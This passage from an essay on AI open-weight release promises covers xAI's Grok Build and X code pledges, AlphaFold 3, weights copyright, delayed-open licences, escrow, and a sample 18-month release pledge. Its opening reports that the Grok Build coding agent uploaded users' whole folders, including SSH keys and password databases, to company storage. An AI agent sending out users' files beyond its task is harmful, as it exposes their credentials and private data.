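xAI can also release code very quickly. Grok Build is its coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on a user's computer. In July 2026 users discovered that it could upload the entire folder in which they ran it to xAI's storage on Google Cloud. One user who had started it in a home directory reported seeing it upload SSH keys, which give access to other computers, along with a password database, documents and photos.

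xAI switched off the feature, and Musk promised to delete everything it had collected. On 15 July the company published the program's code, nearly 845,000 lines, under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, presumed that xAI wanted to regain its users' trust, and found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled. Anyone can now make the same check and run the program with a different AI model. But the code cannot prove that xAI deleted the data from its servers, and xAI did not release the Grok model behind the product.

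Musk made a much larger promise the same day. He wrote that X would open its entire codebase "with no exceptions" once it had finished checking for security weaknesses. He also promised to let outside reviewers confirm that X ran the same code it published. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*, noted that Musk gave no timeline and did not explain what would happen to security systems or commercial technology. FOSS Force's *Elon to Open Source X's Codebase* (2026) also criticized Musk for not defining "open".

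Ten days later, Musk posted that the code would be open and audited the following month. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克推动X全面开源* (2026) that X had still not named a licence, a download location or an auditor. It was also unclear whether X would keep the code up to date or publish it only once.

August passed, and on 10 September SpaceXAI's list of projects included an updated version of the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, but not the full codebase. X does not appear to have published the rest from another account. The delay may be justified, because releasing the code of a working social network before fixing its weaknesses would help attackers. In that case, Musk should have waited until the review was finished before naming a month.

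X's earlier releases give some idea of what to expect. In March 2023 the company published part of its recommendation algorithm but, according to It's FOSS, did not keep the code updated as promised. In January 2026 Musk promised that X would publish all the code that decides what users see within a week. Gizmodo reported that governments and the public were then criticising X because its Grok account was producing sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent.

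X published code that month. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* thought it did little to help anyone understand how the network works. Mullick reported a more specific complaint, that X's releases had left out AI components that influence the ranking. Someone reading the code could see that a model scored each post, for instance, but not why one post scored higher than another.

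### AlphaFold 3 and the scientists

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the program's code, although the journal normally expects authors to share code that readers need to check their results. *Science* had made a similar exception for Celera's genome data in 2001. Instead of the code, Google DeepMind offered a free website where scientists could request a limited number of predictions a day for non-commercial research, but could not test most new drug molecules. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, so DeepMind had a commercial reason to withhold the code.

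Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter of protest to the journal. They argued that without the code, nobody could properly test the paper's claims or build on them. DeepMind had also raised their expectations by publishing the code of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, under the Apache 2.0 license.

Within days of the paper's publication, DeepMind said it would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. On 11 November 2024 it published the code for non-commercial use and let academic researchers apply for the weights, though it could refuse their requests. Its terms also forbade using the model's predictions to train a similar model.

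DeepMind therefore met its deadline. It had limited the promise to "academic use" from the start, though a scientist who remembered only "within six months" might have felt cheated. A biologist at a small drug company got almost nothing from the release. By then, other developers had built similar models from the published description, and some allowed commercial use, so the restriction protected less than it would have in May.

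### Journal readers and social media users

The scientists who protested had more influence over DeepMind than Musk's followers had over xAI. DeepMind's researchers publish in journals, depend on other scientists to review and test their work, and trained AlphaFold on protein structures that academics had spent decades collecting and sharing. The protesters also asked specifically for the code behind one paper and could appeal to the journal's rules.

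*Nature* could have refused to print the paper until DeepMind supplied the code, but it gave up that power when it published. After May, it could only wait, along with its readers, for DeepMind to release the code as promised. The journal would have helped its readers more by making the code a condition of publication.

When Musk promised to open X's code, a popular YouTuber, JerryRigEverything, replied, "Don't you say this every few months?" The reply reminded readers of Musk's record but did him no harm. His followers had no editor to complain to, and nobody who wanted Grok 3 could withhold anything xAI needed.

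But users did get xAI to act quickly over Grok Build. Programmers can switch between several coding agents in minutes, and few would keep one that might copy their passwords. The comparison between the two cases is imperfect, because a product that is losing trust is more urgent than an old model that few people are waiting for. Still, they suggest that the source of the pressure, whether a journal or a social network, matters less than whether the people complaining can take something away from the company.

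xAI kept its promise on Grok 1. It narrowed its promise on Grok 2.5, because it released the model under a licence that is not open source, and X likewise narrowed the January promise about its algorithm by leaving out parts that affect the ranking. The promises to release Grok 3 and all of X's code are unfulfilled. Google DeepMind kept its promise on AlphaFold 3, which had never extended beyond academic use.

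## How an AI developer could bind itself to release a model

xAI had not published Grok 3 by the end of February 2026, and nobody could make it do so. Musk had made the promise in a post, which gave nobody a signed contract or a copy of the model. A developer wanting to make a firmer promise could borrow several methods from the software industry, but some work less well for models because weights differ from code.

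### Copyright in a list of numbers

Open-source licences rest on copyright, which may not cover a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law probably does not protect them. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and it compares a person prompting an AI system to a client instructing an artist. Henderson and Lemley think developers are in much the same position, because they choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

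A developer could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from a program that people wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the courts have not settled the question. Developers use software licences anyway, and the same study found permissive ones on 61.4% of the top 500 models.

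If Henderson and Lemley are right, Meta could enforce the conditions in its Llama licence only as a contract, against people who had agreed to them. Someone who got the model file from a friend might not be bound by them. That would help users, but ordinary open-source licences also leave them unsure of their rights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) warns that most permissive licences do not mention data, and that a developer might try to charge royalties once its model was widely used. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* describes a newer licence, OpenMDW, that expressly covers trained parameters.

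The doubt about whether copyright protects model weights also affects a promise to release a model later. While a developer keeps the weights secret, secrecy protects them whether or not copyright does, so permission to use them is useless to anyone who does not have the file.

### Why a fork helps less

In practice a developer cannot take back weights it has published. Henderson and Lemley recount that in 2023 Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, then gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no way to remove every copy of a model once the public has downloaded it.

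Users of a published model are therefore fairly safe, but if the developer keeps the next one closed, they have a weaker remedy than software users. When Redis changed its licence, the programmers behind Valkey could keep improving the last open version. People with a model's weights can train it further, but building a much better successor would normally require training a new model, and few organisations can afford the computing power.

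Even running the largest models is expensive. Serving and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, as it had promised, the files took up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*).

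Most users of an abandoned model would switch to another developer's. They have had plenty of choice so far, and developers build on one another's work. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, a US company, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training its own open model, Inkling. But switching works only while some other company still chooses to publish its models, whereas Valkey's programmers already had the code they needed.

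### Licences that open on a set date

The simplest way is to use an irrevocable licence, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but this does not commit the company to releasing a model it has not yet published.

Software companies have also tried releasing software under a proprietary licence and moving it to an open one on a planned schedule. The Open Source Initiative's *A historic view of the practice to delay releasing Open Source software* calls this delayed open source publication. Two standard licences make the move automatic.

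HashiCorp adopted the Business Source License for Terraform. Under this licence, each version of the code becomes open source on a date the company chooses, but no later than the fourth anniversary of that version's publication (SPDX, *Business Source License 1.1*).

The delay before release runs separately for each version. The law firm Goodwin's *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024) gives the example of a company that publishes version 1.0 on 1 January 2024 with a three-year delay, and version 1.1 on 1 June. Version 1.0 becomes open on 1 January 2027, but users have to wait until 1 June 2027 for the improvements in version 1.1.

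The Functional Source License allows any use except a competing commercial product. SPDX's *Functional Source License, Version 1.1, ALv2 Future License* "irrevocably" grants everyone an Apache 2.0 licence from the second anniversary of publication. The Business Source License does not contain the word "irrevocably". Sentry, the software company that introduced the Functional Source License, chose two years because that gave a company some protection from competitors and a reason to keep improving its product.

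A developer can publish a model under a licence whose restrictions end on a set date. Nobody at the company has to do anything when that date arrives. Users already have the code and the future licence, and a new owner cannot take back either. xAI could have published Grok 2.5 this way in August 2025, with its restrictions ending in August 2027.

A dated licence would not have helped with Grok 3. MariaDB, which created the Business Source License, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the source code is always public and only the permission changes. With an unpublished model, users would receive permission but have nothing to run. A developer could publish the weights at launch and let its restrictions expire later. But if weights have no copyright, a competitor that obtained a copy indirectly might ignore the restrictions from the start, so a developer that feared competition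 would probably prefer to keep the weights private.

Unfamiliar license terms can also put users off. The model developer Arcee AI tried the Business Source License for Mergekit, its toolkit for combining models, and then dropped the license. The company's *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* explains that even people who were free to use the toolkit had to ask their lawyers first.

### A custodian with its own copy

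If a model is still secret, someone outside the company needs a copy to ensure its release. The developer could deposit the weights with a custodian, who would be instructed to publish them if the company missed its release date. Firms already sell this kind of deposit, called escrow. Codekeeper, for example, advertises it in *What is AI escrow?* to businesses that fear losing an AI system they depend on.

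The custodian would need the complete weights, the code to run them and the right to publish both. It would also need a test for default that it could apply without asking the company, such as whether a set date had passed.

The main objection is that a thief would have one more place to steal the weights from. *Proof of Retention* suggests a safer way to preserve models without creating new copies. The developer registers a fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if the file did, and regularly posts a mathematical proof that it still holds the same file. An auditor would have to check the file at the start, because otherwise the developer could register a string of zeros instead of the model. The proofs would show that the developer could still keep its promise, but if it refused, nobody else would have a copy to publish.

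Häggström reports in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An outside copy would be most useful after the company ceased to exist.

### Contracts, regulators and a public registry

A developer could also write a release date into its contracts with paying customers, or a funder could make the date a condition of a grant. The contract should allow a court to order the release, since damages paid to one customer would not give anyone else the model. However, customers can give up their rights, and a developer might offer them discounts to do so. A charity that had funded the model in order to make it public would have less reason to give up its rights.

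A regulator can demand a release date when the company needs its approval, such as for a merger. It can also bind later owners, as the FTC did with N-Data. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) instead proposes a general rule requiring leading developers to publish small counterparts of their largest models after a set delay. The government would enforce the rule through existing laws such as export controls. Researchers could learn a good deal from the small models, but a business waiting for the full model would not get it.

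A registry would settle what a company had promised, though it could not force a release. Contreras proposed one for patent pledges, ideally run by patent offices so that anyone who looked up a patent would see the promises attached to it. The office would date-stamp each pledge and freeze its text. A company could still record a change or a withdrawal, but the earlier versions would stay public. Users could cite the entry when they argued that they had relied on a pledge, and a buyer of the patents could hardly claim not to have known about it. Contreras added that Congress could require buyers to honour registered pledges.

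Getting companies to use the registry would be harder. Contreras expected few to register voluntarily, and doubted that requiring them to would work without an agency motivated to enforce the rule. In 1947 a US court ordered the registration of certain patent licences, but a 2014 inspection of the patent office's records found none of them. Contreras therefore favoured incentives, such as protection from some antitrust claims for companies that registered their pledges.

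An AI version could build on the proposal in *AI Model Registries* (2024), which recommends that developers register their models and state whether each is open source. If the registry also recorded the promised release date, anyone could list the overdue promises.

### A promise to release in 18 months

Suppose that Orrin, an imaginary AI developer, launches a model called Orrin 1 on 1 March 2027 and wants Ana Ruiz to build her pump-design software on it. It could promise her this:

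1. By 1 September 2028 we will publish the complete weights of Orrin 1, as launched, and the code needed to run them.
2. We grant everyone a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use, change and share them for any purpose, under every right we own. It starts on the day of publication.
3. Within 30 days of launch we will deposit a copy with the custodian, which will publish it if we have not done so by 1 October 2028.
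4. We will not transfer the model to anyone who has not signed this promise.
5. Only a court order or the safety panel can postpone publication. The panel may do so for six months at a time, if it finds in writing that publication would add serious danger beyond that of models anyone can already download.
6. This promise is part of our contract with every paying customer, and any of them may ask a court to enforce it.

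If a larger company bought Orrin's shares, Orrin would still exist and its contracts would still bind it. If Orrin sold only the model, a clause would require the buyer to sign first. Orrin might break that clause, but the custodian would still have its copy of the model and its instructions. The Ethernet manufacturers had no such protection when a new owner replaced the $1,000 licence.

Bankruptcy is harder to plan for. A US court might approve a sale of the model free of Orrin's promises, as manufacturers feared in Nortel's case. The trustee who runs a bankrupt company can also reject many contracts the company has yet to perform, which would leave Ruiz with a claim for money Orrin did not have. The deposited copy is her best protection, because the custodian can release it without Orrin. But the weights might be Orrin's most valuable asset, so creditors could ask the court to block the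 release, and it is uncertain who would win. Orrin would improve Ruiz's chances by handing over the file and paying the custodian at launch, while it was still solvent.

Orrin might instead publish on time but on worse terms, as xAI did with Grok 2.5. The second clause guards against that, because Orrin has already granted the licence. Orrin might also publish a weaker model under the same name, so it should register a fingerprint at launch that anyone can compare with the published file. If Orrin replaces the model with Orrin 1.1 after two months, Ruiz would probably move to the new version, which the promise does not cover. To cover it, Orrin would have to promise to open each later version 18 months after that version's launch.

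Authors and publishers could also obstruct a release with copyright claims. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) explains that if a model's weights contain copies of books, courts in any country where the developer distributes the model may be able to hear a copyright claim, wherever the training took place. In 2025 the High Court in London found no infringement by the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the model did not store its training data. Evidence of stored copies might have changed the result. Orrin's promise makes an exception only for a court order, because a developer can nearly always cite some legal risk as a reason not to release.

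### The case against promising

The safety panel exists to deal with dangers discovered after launch. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can never undo an open release, while a company that waits gives up nothing permanently because it can still release the model later. Orrin has promised to publish before anyone has had much time to study the model. Researchers might discover in the seventeenth month that, with a little extra training, it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would offer little protection, because further training on a few harmful examples can be enough to remove the refusals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore rejects any "precommitment to release open-weight models, regardless of the risks".

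Thinking Machines publishes its own models but wants to keep its discretion over releases. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access in stages, from a small group to the general public and eventually to open weights, but only if the evidence supports each step. Four outside organisations tested its Inkling model before release. The company also retrained copies to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking than models people could already download.

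This reasoning is strongest against a promise to publish a company's best model immediately. After 18 months, other developers would probably have published models as capable as Orrin 1, and defenders would have had time to repair weaknesses it could exploit. Thinking Machines accepts that a model it holds back today may become less risky. But comparing a model with existing ones has a flaw. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable.

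An early promise can also make a model safer, because a developer that knows before training that it will publish the model can leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist tampering far better than models that developers patch after training, though a user can still supply the missing information.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

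A company that judges the danger by itself can use a safety exception to excuse any retreat from its pledge. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that developers currently make release decisions entirely on their own judgment, with no shared standards. Some have used safety exceptions in good faith. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests and released it the following month. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reported that Thinking Machines held back a smaller model, Inkling-Small, and promised to release its weights once testing was finished. The company later did so. But if either company had cancelled its release, outsiders could not have told whether the reason was danger or money. Thinking Machines has not yet published the conditions under which it would stop a release.

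Outside testers cannot hold a company to its pledge if the company decides what to do with their findings. Orrin should appoint its panel before launch and have no power to dismiss the members. The panel would need the model's weights, since Tse and colleagues consider full access necessary for auditing an open model. It should decide only whether publication would add serious danger, as Orrin's promise specifies, and should not weigh lost sales or rivals' progress.

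The panel would have its own bias toward delay, because its members would take the blame if someone used the model in an attack, while few people would notice a needless delay. Each postponement therefore ends after six months unless the panel finds again, in writing, that the danger remains. In the meantime, Orrin could give selected researchers access. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model before offering it more widely and finally publishing the weights.

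The panel might keep renewing its decision. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* predicts that some weights may in future go only to verified users, and Orrin 1's could be among them. Ruiz might qualify for access, but she would not have the open model she had planned for.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a modest reason to publish their models by exempting open ones from part of Article 53, which sets out duties for general-purpose AI. To qualify, a model's licence must allow people to access, use, change and distribute it, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the parameters, architecture and usage information must be public and that the provider must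 not monetise the model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they show how it intends to enforce the Act.

Orrin could not claim the exemption during the 18 months its model was closed. Even after publication, it might have trouble qualifying if it kept charging customers such as Ruiz for access.

The most capable models, which carry systemic risk, do not qualify for the exemption. Their providers must also notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The exemption therefore gives developers no incentive to release the models they are most reluctant to give away. If Orrin broke its promise to publish a less powerful model, it would lose the chance of an exemption, but the Act would not require it to release the weights.
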